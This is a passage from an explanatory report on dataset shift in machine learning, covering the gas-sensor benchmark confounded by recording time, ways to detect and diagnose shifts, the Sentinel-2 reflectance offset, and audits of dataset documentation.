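By the summer of 2021, other publications had cited the wind-tunnel dataset more than 100 times. Dennler and colleagues identified at least 17 that had used it to test classification methods and asked their authors to re-evaluate the results. They also worried that researchers may have abandoned good methods without publishing them, because the methods scored 80% on a sound dataset when others had reported nearly 100% on this one.

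Some of the 17 papers are about artificial noses, but at least five present general mathematical methods for clustering data or decomposing large tables, and use the gas recordings as one example. An inflated score probably matters less in those papers. Their authors also had little reason to know that metal oxide sensors drift, so they relied on the dataset's description more than most.

The best-known result in the group is from *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Imam and Cleland, 2019). Imam and Cleland modelled a network on the brain region that first processes smells and ran it on Loihi, an Intel chip that imitates how nerve cells exchange brief electrical pulses. The network learned each of the ten gases from a single sample of one reading from each of the 72 sensors at one moment. Imam and Cleland then replaced 60% of the readings with random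 values, to imitate background smells, and tested whether the network could still identify the gas.

Imam and Cleland scored the network's output by its *Jaccard similarity* to each learned pattern, which is the number of elements two patterns share divided by the number that occur in either. Two patterns that share 60 of 80 different pulses have a similarity of 0.75, the threshold for recognition. The network passed this test for all ten gases. They wrote that the algorithm "generalizes broadly beyond experience".

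In *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023) ran Imam and Cleland's published code and obtained the same result for toluene. They then used readings from 15 seconds into the recording, before any toluene had entered the tunnel, and the network labelled them as toluene just as well. Imam and Cleland had not subtracted the baseline, so the network could have been identifying the state of the sensors rather than the gas.

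Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker also objected that Imam and Cleland had mostly tested the network on the same samples it had learned, with noise added. This objection would apply even to a dataset without drift. When noise replaced 60% of a sample's 72 readings, about 29 were still exactly as they had been in training. When Dennler and his colleagues trained the network on one recording and tested it on a second recording of the same gas at the same settings, with noise added, it failed to identify the gas. After they subtracted the baseline, it failed even without the noise.

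They also showed that the original task was easy. An eight-line Python program stored the ten samples in a lookup table, counted how many values a noisy sample shared with each, and picked the gas with the most matches. A noisy toluene sample matches the stored toluene sample in about 29 places and usually matches the others in far fewer. The program was at least as accurate as the network, and faster.

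The critics accept that the network restores learned signals from noise, and they call putting such a realistic model of the brain on this chip a major milestone. In the original work, Imam and Cleland set out to solve the problem of signals hidden by unpredictable interference, and the noise test does address it. But the broader claim that the system can learn a smell and recognise it the next time lacks support.

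### The benchmark in 2025

Researchers continued to use the wind-tunnel data after the fault became known. In *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a method that identifies known gases and rejects unknown ones. In each test they treated six gases as known and four as unknown. The method rejected 99.57% of the recordings of unknown gases while wrongly rejecting 5% of those of known gases. The paper cites neither critique.

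They worked with one position in the tunnel at a time, where each gas has 300 recordings. For training, they chose 60% of the recordings of the known gases at random. Vergara and colleagues had made those 300 recordings close together in time, so the training and test recordings came from the same period. The input also covered all 260 seconds, including the clean air at the start.

The fault could be especially serious when a model must reject unknown gases. Each unknown gas was recorded in a period that is absent from the training data, so a model could reject it because the sensors are in an unfamiliar state, regardless of the gas. Chen and colleagues did scale each sensor's readings, and their method may well recognise real chemical differences too. Running the method on the first 20 seconds alone would help separate the two explanations.

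Their results contain a warning sign that a user can notice without knowing anything about gas sensors. Even the simplest method they compared identified the known gases with an accuracy of 1.0000. When a basic method gets everything right on a supposedly difficult problem, a user should look for a shortcut in the data.

Chen and colleagues present their method as robust to drift, but by "drift" they mostly mean differences in signal strength between positions. They trained and tested it separately at each position, so they did not test whether a model trained in one month would work in another.

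### A benchmark split by week

Some newer benchmarks account for time from the start. For *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) collected breath samples from 1,234 people over 13 weeks and recorded each sample with a 17-channel electronic nose. The participants were healthy or had one of eight diseases. For each disease, the benchmark reserves certain weeks for testing and uses the others for training, and no person appears in both sets.

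The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Poddiakov and colleagues compared the split by week with a random split.

| Group to identify | Method | Random split | Split by week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | InceptionTime | 0.812 | 0.746 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Graphormer | 0.831 | 0.767 |
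| Hepatitis | CatBoost | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Healthy | Convolutional network | 0.674 | 0.600 |

Across all methods and diseases, the typical drop was between 0.05 and 0.12. This is much smaller than the drop in the wind tunnel, perhaps because several groups of patients visited the clinic in the same weeks.

Poddiakov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the day of measurement, from 1 to 71, from the sensor readings alone. Its median error was 2–3 days. If the samples were spread evenly, always guessing the middle day would give a median error of about 18 days. They fitted the model to the full dataset, which may make the error look too low, so a user who repeats the test should calculate the error on samples held back from training. The model relied mostly on the sensors' baseline, as in the wind tunnel.

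The split by week is stricter than a random one but does not always match real use. For diabetes, the test weeks are the first three, so the models were trained on later patients and tested on earlier ones. This shows whether a model works in a different period, but a clinic would need it to work with sensors that have aged further.

Splitting by time leaves other shortcuts in the data. The healthy participants were 41 years old on average, while those with lung cancer were 67. A model given only a person's age identified the healthy group with an AUC of 0.967, far above any result from the sensors. For tuberculosis, age and gender together gave 0.923. Poddiakov and colleagues publish these figures and recommend such comparisons. Without them, a developer could add age to the inputs and attribute the improvement to the electronic nose.

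### Testing for time and order

The same checks work for many kinds of recorded data, as long as the recordings have a time, a batch number or at least a sequence. If the table has no such column, the file names or the order of the rows may help. File modification dates are less reliable, because copying a file can change them.

A plot of class against time, with a row for each class and a mark for each recording, shows whether the classes were recorded in separate blocks. To measure this, one can predict the class of each recording from the class of the recording nearest to it in time. With ten equally common classes in random order, the prediction will be right about 10% of the time. If the classes were recorded in separate blocks, as in the wind-tunnel benchmark, it will nearly always be right. The plot is worth repeating with instrument, site and operator in place of time, since class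 may also be linked to any of these.

One check is to train a classifier only on signal that should hold no information about the class. This could be a gas sensor's reading in clean air, the silence before the first word of a speech recording, a corner of a photograph's background, or the patient number in a table. With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%. On 1,000 independent test recordings, the standard error is just under one percentage point, so luck could explain an accuracy of 12% but not 20%. Recordings from the same batch are rarely independent, which makes the real margin wider.

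A result at chance level does not rule out a problem with the dataset, because a sensor's gain can change without affecting its reading in clean air. The responses to the gas will then still depend on the date.

**The data should be split by batch**, with all the recordings from a batch, week or site kept together in either the training part or the test part. This only works if every class occurs in at least two batches. If someone recorded all the toluene in one week, holding that week back leaves no toluene in the training part. Drift and class are then confounded, and the user should not rely on the dataset for classification, however good the score from a random split.

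Someone checking the dataset can train the same model on a random split and on a split by batch, then compare the scores. The two training sets need to be the same size, because a smaller one could lower the score by itself. The figures in the table below are invented, for a problem with two equally common classes.

| Signal without information | Random split | Split by batch | Likely explanation |
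|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 89% | No sign of a problem with the order |
| 80% | 95% | 60% | The model relies largely on the state of the instrument |
| 80% | 95% | 93% | The background reveals the class, but the model hardly depends on it |
| 50% | 90% | 65% | The conditions alter the response itself, or the things measured have changed |
| 80% | 95% | Impossible | Each class has only one batch |

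In the second and fourth cases, the score from the split by batch is the one to report because it is closer to what a new user can expect. It still covers only the conditions in the dataset, so a model that performs well on every week of one laboratory's recordings may fail on recordings from another laboratory's sensors.

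## Using the documentation to find the cause of a shift

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still differ from the data that a model trained on it receives a year later. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag suspicious chest X-rays. From February to March 2026, the average brightness of the images rises from 104 to 112, and the share that the model flags rises from 10% to 15%. The staff need to know whether these changes are more than chance, what kind of shift they reflect and what caused it. Statistical tests help with the first two questions, but finding the cause usually depends on what people wrote down.

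### Detecting the change

A *two-sample test* compares old data with new data and gives a *p-value*, the probability that a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both samples came from the same distribution. Many people treat a p-value below 5% as a detection. For a single feature such as brightness, people often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every possible threshold, it compares the share of old values below the threshold with the share of new values below it, then takes the largest gap. If 50% of the old images but only 30% of the new ones have a brightness below 100, the largest gap is at least 20 percentage points.

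With 100 images in each sample, a gap of about 0.19 counts as a detection, and with 10,000, a gap of 0.02 is enough. Small samples can therefore miss a serious shift, and very large ones will reveal differences too small to matter.

The *classifier test* checks many features at once. The user mixes old and new rows, trains a program on half of them to tell which are new, and scores it on the other half. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) states the underlying principle that such a program can do no better than chance if nothing has shifted. Even without a shift, the measured accuracy varies by chance. With 200 test rows, half of them new, an accuracy from 43% to 57% is unremarkable. With 20,000 rows, the range narrows to 49.3–50.7%.

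In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared detection methods on two collections of small images, which they altered in ten ways. The classifier test detected 21% of the shifts with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000. The best method detected 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. It runs the existing model on old and new images and compares the outputs, so the hospital could use it without training anything.

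Testing many features separately leads to false alarms. If someone tests 100 unrelated features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 99% chance that at least one will appear to have shifted. Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 100 features then needs a p-value below 0.05%, and the gap needed to detect a shift with 100 images per sample grows from 0.19 to 0.29. Repeating a test also leads to false alarms. A monitor that runs every day at the 5% level will raise about 18 a year.

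Related rows also cause false alarms, because they contain less information than the same number of independent rows. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used mammography exams of four images each and always kept each exam's images together when sampling. A user who treats the four images as if they came from four independent patients will overestimate the amount of evidence.

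A real shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in the training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, although people had assumed the two sets were alike. The difference was far too large to be chance, but it did not noticeably affect the model. To check whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labelling the new examples that the classifier test most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's predictions on those. In their experiments, this took far fewer labels than labelling the whole new dataset.

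Monitoring a model's accuracy does not replace testing its inputs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, whose data include X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged, found that performance alone was a poor indicator of drift. Measuring accuracy also requires labels, which may arrive months after the images.

### Identifying the type of shift

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, present DetectShift, a program that tests five distributions separately: the features x, the labels y, the two together, the features given the label (x | y) and the label given the features (y | x). It measures each change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new data, of the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's new probability and its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed.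 The divergences add up in two ways:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y | x) = KL(y) + KL(x | y).

DetectShift estimates KL(x), KL(y) and KL(x, y) with classifiers that tell old rows from new ones, and finds the other two by subtraction.

The influenza example from the first section shows how to read the results. In that example, the share of visitors with influenza rises from 5% to 20% while the symptoms stay the same.

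| Distribution | KL divergence from summer to winter |
|---|---|
| Features and labels together (x, y) | 0.140 |
| Labels (y) | 0.140 |
| Features given the label (x \| y) | 0 |
| Features (x) | 0.040 |
| Label given the features (y \| x) | 0.100 |

Four of the five distributions change, although the only cause is that influenza has become more common. The distribution of x | y stays the same, which helps identify the cause. Maia Polo and colleagues saw this pattern when they changed only the class frequencies in collections of photographs and product reviews. In many of their settings, DetectShift found every kind of shift except one in x | y.

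To check whether a difference could be due to chance, DetectShift shuffles the tags "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data differ at least as much as the real data. To test for a shift in x | y (the features given the label), it shuffles the tags only among rows with the same label. To test for a shift in y | x (the label given the features), it replaces the labels in the new data with random draws from a model of how labels depend on features, so the false alarm rate is correct only if that model is accurate.

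The test for x needs no labels for the new data, but the other four tests do, so the hospital would have to ask radiologists to label a sample of the March images.

Roschewitz and colleagues avoid this requirement for medical images. Their method estimates from the model's outputs how common the disease is among the new patients, then resamples the old images to match. If the old and new images no longer differ, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, it reports a covariate shift, meaning that the images have changed. In that case, it also reports a prevalence shift if the model's outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

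The method needs both the images and the outputs because they reveal different changes. On 250 mammography exams, a test of the outputs alone detected 25% of the scanner shifts, whereas nearly all the tests based on image features detected at least 80%. With 500 new images (250 exams for the mammography data), the full method correctly classified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner shifts. It needed 1,000 images to classify 85% of mixed shifts correctly. Roschewitz and colleagues produced these shifts by resampling existing datasets, so they knew the correct answers. In a hospital, several things may change at once in ways that they did not simulate.

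The software library dashi, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues released in 2026, compares many batches of data instead of two samples. A user divides the data by month or by hospital, and dashi calculates a distance between every pair of batches, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It then plots each batch as a point, with similar batches close together. A sudden change appears as a wide gap between consecutive months, and a seasonal pattern appears as a loop. None of this requires labels. If the data has labels, dashi can also train a model on each batch and test it on all the others.

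| Method | Question | Labels for the new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier test, or DetectShift for x | Have the features changed? | No |
| DetectShift for the other four distributions | Which part of p(x, y) has changed? | Yes |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | Is it prevalence, the images or both? | No |
| dashi, distances between batches | When or where did the data change? | No |
| dashi, models trained on each batch | Where does a model stop working? | Yes |

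None of these methods identifies the cause of a shift. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a shift caused by a new scanner from one caused by a new group of patients, and they suggest adding recorded information about the images.

Maia Polo and colleagues faced the same limit with Brazilian credit data from August 2019 to May 2020. The labels recorded whether people fell behind on a debt over the following three months. From February 2020, changes in the labels made up a larger share of the total shift. The team suspects that banks had given customers more time to pay during the pandemic, but they drew that explanation from their knowledge of events in Brazil, not from the tests.

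### Splitting the data by recorded condition

The hospital has two scanners. In February, images from scanner A had an average brightness of 100 and those from scanner B an average of 120. Scanner A produced 80% of the images, so the overall average was 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 120 = 104. At least two changes could have raised this average to 112.

| | February | March, if the mix changed | March, if scanner A changed |
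|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images from A and B | 80%, 20% | 40%, 60% | 80%, 20% |
| Average of scanner A | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Average of scanner B | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Overall average | 104 | 112 | 112 |

The staff cannot distinguish the two cases from the overall average. If every image has a scanner field, they can calculate the average for each scanner and know within minutes which case applies. Without this field, they could look for two peaks in a histogram of brightness, but the peaks will merge if the images from each scanner vary by 20 units or more, as X-rays of different people easily might.

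Both changes can happen together, so it helps to calculate how much each contributes. Let w be a scanner's share of the images and m its average, with a prime for the new values. Then

change in overall average = Σ (w′ − w) m + Σ w′ (m′ − m),

where the sums run over the scanners. The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of changes within each scanner. In the table, the first case gives 8 + 0 and the second 0 + 8.

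Splitting the data by scanner can also reveal a shift that leaves the overall average unchanged. If scanner A fell to 88 and the mix became 50/50, the average would still be 104. The staff should therefore split the data regularly, not only after an alarm.

The same calculation works for any recorded condition, such as software version, operator or clinic. But each split leaves fewer images per group and adds tests. Dividing 500 images by two scanners, five operators and five clinics makes 50 groups of ten images on average, enough to detect only a very large change. The staff should start with the conditions most likely to matter and be suspicious of a surprising result in a tiny group.

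Splitting the data by one condition can't isolate the cause of a shift when other conditions change with it. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) combines brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis from several hospitals and lists the scanner, field strength, resolution and number of annotators for each. Models trained on scans from France and the Netherlands scored more than 10% lower at outlining lesions in scans from Ljubljana and Lausanne. Both places used a scanner model that was absent from the training data, but their annotators and patients also differed from those in the training data. The documentation therefore narrows the possible causes but doesn't identify which one lowered the scores.

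If a dataset records enough detail, a user can sometimes separate the possible causes of a shift. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides ten million weather records, each with its time, position and climate type. A model trained on autumn-to-spring data from milder climates had a typical temperature error of 1.6 °C on similar data and 2.6 °C on data from snowy and polar climates in May to July. Both season and climate differed in the second test. Because every record includes the time and climate type, a user can change only the season or only the climate and see which affects the error more.

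Suppose the hospital finds that scanner A now averages 110. The scanner or its patients may have changed. A reference measurement would distinguish these two causes, as in the voltage example, and a record of what happened to the scanner in March might also do so.

### Comparing the data with a log of changes

A *change log* is a dated list of every change to how people collect, process or label the data. It is most useful when it includes the expected effect of each change, because a user can then test whether that change explains a shift. Sentinel-2, a satellite programme that photographs the Earth's land in several spectral bands, is a good example.

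Its files store reflectance, the share of light that a surface reflects, as whole numbers. Users used to divide these numbers by 10,000. The European Space Agency (ESA), in *Level 2A Algorithms and Products*, confirms that this changed on 25 January 2022 with version 04.00 of its processing software. Since then, users have had to remove an offset of 1,000 first:

reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000.

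Jan, a technical manager for Sentinel-2, explains the reason for the offset in *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*. Noise can make the measured value of a very dark surface negative. The old software replaced negative values with the lowest permitted number, which lost information. The offset leaves room to store these values.

The change matters for the vegetation index that many users calculate to find out how green an area is:

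index = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

Take a field with a reflectance of 0.05 in red and 0.35 in near-infrared.

| How the user reads the file | Red | Near-infrared | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old file, old rule | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| New file, new rule | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| New file, old rule | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| New file, offset removed twice | −0.05 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

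With the old rule, the field appears to have lost a third of its greenness overnight. For bare soil with reflectances of 0.25 and 0.35, the same mistake lowers the index only from 0.17 to 0.13. Because the error varies, adding a constant to the index would not repair the data, and the user has to make the correction before calculating the index. One user on the ESA forum had used fieldwork to set an index threshold for bare ground, but found that it no longer suited the new images. Subtracting 1,000 from both bands gave more plausible results, though the user was unsure whether this was the right solution.

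If the software change recorded in the log caused the shift, every band will rise by 0.10 in files from the new software and in no others. If a user finds exactly that, the explanation is almost certainly right. A matching date alone would be much weaker evidence, because in an organisation that adds an entry every week, some entry will lie within a few days of any shift.

ESA handled the change well in most respects. It announced the change in October 2021. In *Copernicus Sentinel-2 processing baseline update postponed to January 2022*, it delayed the change to give users more time and promised sample files. It also put the offset in each file's metadata, where software can read it. Users should rely on this entry rather than the photograph's date, because old photographs that ESA reprocesses with the new software will also have the offset. Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade*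 warned users in its region of a high risk to their own products.

Some distributors correct the values before users receive them. Sentinel Hub, a satellite data platform, does this by default, as it explains in *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat*. Someone who also follows ESA's rule will remove the offset twice. An index of 1.50 would reveal the error, since the index cannot exceed 1 when both reflectances are positive, but other pixels may look normal. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, warn that changing the data provider between training and use can cause a shift that nobody notices, because the resulting map still looks plausible. The log must therefore record the distributor's processing as well as the satellite operator's.

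A log can also be wrong or incomplete. TerraMesh, a large collection of satellite images for machine learning, comes with a statement that its makers removed the offset from images taken after the change. In *EO-VAE*, Lehmann, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted the lowest value in each image against its date and found a sharp drop in January 2022, with many later values near −1,000. They concluded that the makers had not removed the offset consistently. But ESA's own files contain no negative numbers and use 0 for missing pixels, so values near −1,000 could instead mean that someone subtracted the offset from every pixel, including the missing ones. Users would need to correct the images again in the first case and mark some pixels as missing in the second. A step-by-step processing history would show which explanation is right.

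### Keeping the log up to date

A datasheet that nobody revises after publication cannot explain a later change. The hospital in the example might keep a log like this one with its datasheet:

| Date | Change | Data affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | A new radiologist starts labelling | Labels with code F | Unknown; 50 images labelled by both the new and an experienced radiologist |
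| 2 March 2026 | Technician updates scanner A's software from 5.1 to 5.2 | All later images from scanner A | Two test objects, one dark and one bright, each 10 units brighter than the day before |
| 9 March 2026 | A clinic for patients over 70 opens | Images with clinic code 3 | More images of older patients |

The entry for 2 March explains the rise of scanner A from 100 to 110. If this explanation is correct, the rise happened in one day and affected patients of every age. If the new clinic were the cause instead, the images from other clinics would have stayed the same. The staff can check these predictions because the images have dates, scanner codes and clinic codes.

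Measuring something just before and just after a change takes little time, but nobody can do it later. People who make a change should log it even if they expect it to have no effect, since they may be wrong. For an abrupt change, Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend recording it as a boundary between versions of the dataset, so that users can train only on data from one side.

Finding the cause of a shift can depend on records of how the data were collected and stored. The team used dashi to analyze notes from about 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain, from 2014 to 2025. The notes changed abruptly at the end of 2014, and the team could attribute this to new protocols and a new storage system. They had no established cause for a second change, in March 2020. The pandemic lockdown reduced the variety of emergencies, which may explain the change, but dispatchers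 may also have begun to write their notes differently. The text alone may not show which mattered more.

### Choosing a response

| Cause | Response | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument gives different readings for the same thing | Recalibrate | Reference measurements from before and after |
| Software stores or processes the values differently | Reprocess | The old and new rules, and a list of affected files |
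| Known kinds of case have become more or less common | Reweight | The new proportions |
| People apply the labels differently | Relabel | Dated instructions and access to the original items |
| The label depends on the features in a new way, or the new cases have no counterpart in the old data | Retrain | Labelled new data |

The hospital's log suggests that recalibration caused the shift. The staff can subtract 10 from scanner A's new images, because the dark and bright test objects shifted by the same amount. If the mix of scanners had changed instead, subtracting anything would have damaged correct images.

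In that case the developers could reweight the training data. The share of images from scanner A would have fallen from 80% to 40%, so each of its images would get a weight of 0.5, and each image from scanner B a weight of 3. The results would then depend heavily on the images from scanner B, so 1,000 training images, 200 of them from scanner B, would be only about as informative as 500 equally weighted ones.

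Maia Polo and colleagues used DetectShift to decide whether to correct for a shift by reweighting. They trained a model on MNIST digits and tested it on mixtures with up to 50% digits from USPS, another handwriting collection. DetectShift found a change in the distribution of x (the images) but none in that of y | x (the labels given the images), so reweighting was suitable, and the reweighted model did better than the original.

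Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting a model's outputs for a new prevalence can seriously harm the model if the real cause of the shift is a change in the images. In the hospital, brighter images may have raised the share of flagged patients from 10% to 15%. A developer who interpreted this rise as more disease would adjust the model to flag even more patients.

A correction needs testing even when there is a good reason for it. When Lehmann and colleagues retrained their model on adjusted TerraMesh data, it reproduced the images less accurately, though it did slightly better at sharpening them. The radar images also came out worse, even though the adjustment did not change them. This suggests that something other than the adjustment contributed, perhaps chance differences between training runs. Before using the correction for every patient, the hospital should compare the model's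 predictions with and without it on a labelled sample of March images.

Finding the cause may take weeks. For sudden shifts in medical data, Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend an urgent review and, if necessary, restricting automated decisions until the model is safe again. The hospital could have radiologists read every X-ray from scanner A in the meantime.

### When nobody recorded the condition

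Suppose the hospital's images have no scanner field. If B is scanner B's share of the images and a is the new average of scanner A, and scanner B still averages 120, the staff know only that

(1 − B) × a + B × 120 = 112.

With B at 20%, a is 110. With B at 40%, a is about 107, and with B at 60%, a is 100. More images would not show which combination is right.

A fact missing from the documentation is sometimes recorded elsewhere. The original files may contain the scanner's serial number, or the appointment system may list the room. If the scanner is known for some images, a developer can use those images to train a program to recognise the scanner, then run the program on the rest. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest something similar for missing patient characteristics. The program will be wrong about some images, and it cannot recognise a scanner that was absent from its training data.

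If the search fails, the staff can still test whether the cause makes a difference to the model's decisions. They can run the model on the March images twice, first unchanged and then assuming scanner A changed, with the correction applied to every image that might have come from it. If only three decisions in 1,000 differ, the cause hardly affects patients. If 60 differ, a radiologist should review those 60. The staff should log the shift as "cause unknown", list both explanations, and record the scanner for each image from that day on. These records will help explain the next shift, but the cause of the March shift may never be known.

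## Whether documentation gets written and whether it helps

Many published datasets have gaps like the hospital's missing scanner field. Two audits, one of download pages and one of papers, found collection dates for only about a fifth of datasets. A leading conference and the European Union have introduced rules that should improve documentation, but neither set mentions calibration.

### How much makers write

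Hugging Face, a platform where people share datasets and models, offers a template for a *dataset card*, the page that documents a dataset. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed the 24,065 datasets on the platform in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a file for the card, but only 30.9% of all the datasets had a card with any text.

Popular datasets had more complete cards. Datasets with a written card received 95.0% of all downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. A good card may attract users, but a large team may also have both the time to write one and a dataset that many people want, so these figures do not establish causation.

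Even the cards that were written tended to describe processing poorly. Five people rated 150 randomly chosen cards on seven aspects, each out of 5. The average was 2.92 for the dataset description and 1.21 for preprocessing. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards and found content in 68% of the sections that describe the dataset, but in only 17% of the sections on its creation. The template puts the source of the data and the annotation process in the sections on creation.

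According to Arda and colleagues, Hugging Face now has more than 500,000 public datasets, about 20 times as many as in March 2023. The early audits therefore cover only a small share of the current datasets.

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined 25 popular datasets each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI. They read only the page from which users download the data. Arda and colleagues looked at papers about datasets. People checked the entries for 102 of the papers, and a language model alone extracted the entries for the other 500.

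| Audit | Sample | How makers collected the data | When | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rondina and colleagues | 100 download pages | 53% | 19% | 39% |
| Arda and colleagues, checked by people | 102 papers | 100% | 26% | 94% |
| Arda and colleagues, model only | 500 papers | 99% | 21% | 96% |

Someone who downloads a dataset without reading its paper may therefore miss most of what the makers wrote about processing. The samples may explain part of the difference, since people who publish a paper about a dataset probably document it more carefully. The dates are usually missing from both places. Kaggle's pages included them most often (48%) and Hugging Face's least often (4%).

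Other entries that would help explain a shift are even rarer. Only 13% of the manually checked papers described how the dataset's makers handled missing data. None of the 100 download pages listed corrections or explained what happens to older versions of the dataset.

Even the high figures for processing need some caution, because both audits checked only whether information was present, so "We removed outliers" may count as much as a numbered list of steps with settings. Neither audit had an item for calibration or instrument settings, so the figures don't show how often dataset makers record them.

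A stricter standard gives much lower scores. *VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard for medical imaging datasets and scores four well-known collections against it. They averaged 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. The standard calls for a machine-readable record of who made each annotation, with which tool and when. One of the four, the lung scan collection LIDC-IDRI, describes its annotation procedure in its original paper, so the low scores partly reflect where and in what form the makers recorded provenance.

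Dataset papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference with a track for datasets, appear to document their data better than journal papers do. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers published in the track from 2021 to 2023 with papers from journals that specialise in describing data. Limits on generalising from the data were stated in 65.08% of the NeurIPS papers and 8.14% of the journal papers. NeurIPS encouraged authors to use documentation templates, which may have helped. But NeurIPS authors also expected other people to train models on their data, whereas many scientists publish data for other purposes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the encouragement.

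### From a detailed account to an empty page

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, by Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), documents its data processing well. The team used an image-editing program to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from two face collections, which gave 720 and 632 pairs of pictures. Five annotators judged each pair by written guidelines, and the team kept only the pairs that at least three of them called "correct", which left 230 (32%) and 144 (23%). If another team repeats these steps and keeps 60%, it will know that its editing program or its annotators behave differently.

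The program's settings and the annotators' screen are in appendices. A reader who saw only the main text, or an auditor who saw only a download page, would underrate the documentation.

A short answer can also be enough. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of simple objects with 3D graphics software and published the code with the data. A processing entry for these pictures could be "none" and a link to the code, which shows how every picture was made. The same answer would be far less useful for X-rays, because it would leave out whatever the scanner did before export.

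A checklist answer may not show how good the documentation is. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for finding unusual objects in images, includes the checklist that NeurIPS asked authors to complete. Its documentation entry is "Yes", with a pointer to a full datasheet in an appendix. A team with a one-paragraph datasheet could have given the same answer. Some documentation is missing entirely, and Yang and colleagues counted 6,578 empty cards on Hugging Face.

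### Evidence that documentation helps

The most direct test of datasheets is Karen Boyd's 2021 experiment, in which 23 machine-learning engineers thought aloud while working with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. The 11 who had a datasheet mentioned those problems earlier and more often than the other 12. This is encouraging, because engineers under time pressure could easily have ignored the datasheet. But the groups were small, and engineers can often recognise an ethical problem from a plain description of the data, whereas finding the cause of a shift may require comparing dates, serial numbers and readings.

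Interviews help explain why dataset makers leave information out. In 2022, Amy Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet template. The practitioners wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and be automated as much as possible. They also found it hard to judge what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. Similarly, a technician who has used the same scanner for years may leave out measurement conditions, such as the scanner's settings, because they seem too obvious to mention.

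Yang and colleagues tried to measure how the usage instructions in a dataset's card affect its popularity. They trained a language model to predict downloads from the card's text, and the predicted downloads fell by 1.85% when they deleted the instructions. The drop is small, and it may reflect only that careful teams tend to write such instructions. The researchers did not remove the instructions from published cards to see how users would respond.

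In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues point to datasheets written for well-known datasets years after their release. These datasheets raised warning signs that might have helped people discover problems earlier. However, someone who writes a datasheet to examine a suspect dataset will look harder than a maker who wants to publish a new dataset.

None of these studies tested whether documentation helps people diagnose dataset shift faster or more accurately. The case for recording measurement conditions rests on individual failures and on the strong argument that a user who has only the readings cannot tell a change in the instrument from a change in the thing measured. Some diagnoses are therefore impossible without a record, but the argument doesn't establish how often people will read the record or how much time it will save them.

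The individual failures show that people can overlook a record for years. Vergara and colleagues published the wind-tunnel data in 2013 with the time of every recording in the file names, but Dennler and colleagues did not publish their analysis of those times until 2021. The known cases may also give too favourable a picture of documentation, because investigators are less likely to find the cause of a failure and write a paper about it when nobody recorded the relevant condition.

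A fairly simple trial could test whether a change log helps analysts find the cause of a dataset shift. Researchers could give analysts a dataset with a shift of known cause and show the log to half of them. If 40% found the cause without the log and 70% with it, the trial would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Some logs should include irrelevant entries, because a log that always contains the answer would make the task too easy.

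### Current rules

When NeurIPS started its datasets track in 2021, it required documentation and recommended datasheets among other templates. It later also required a Croissant file. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that the file must now include responsible-AI entries and that reviewers would see a flag on submissions without them.

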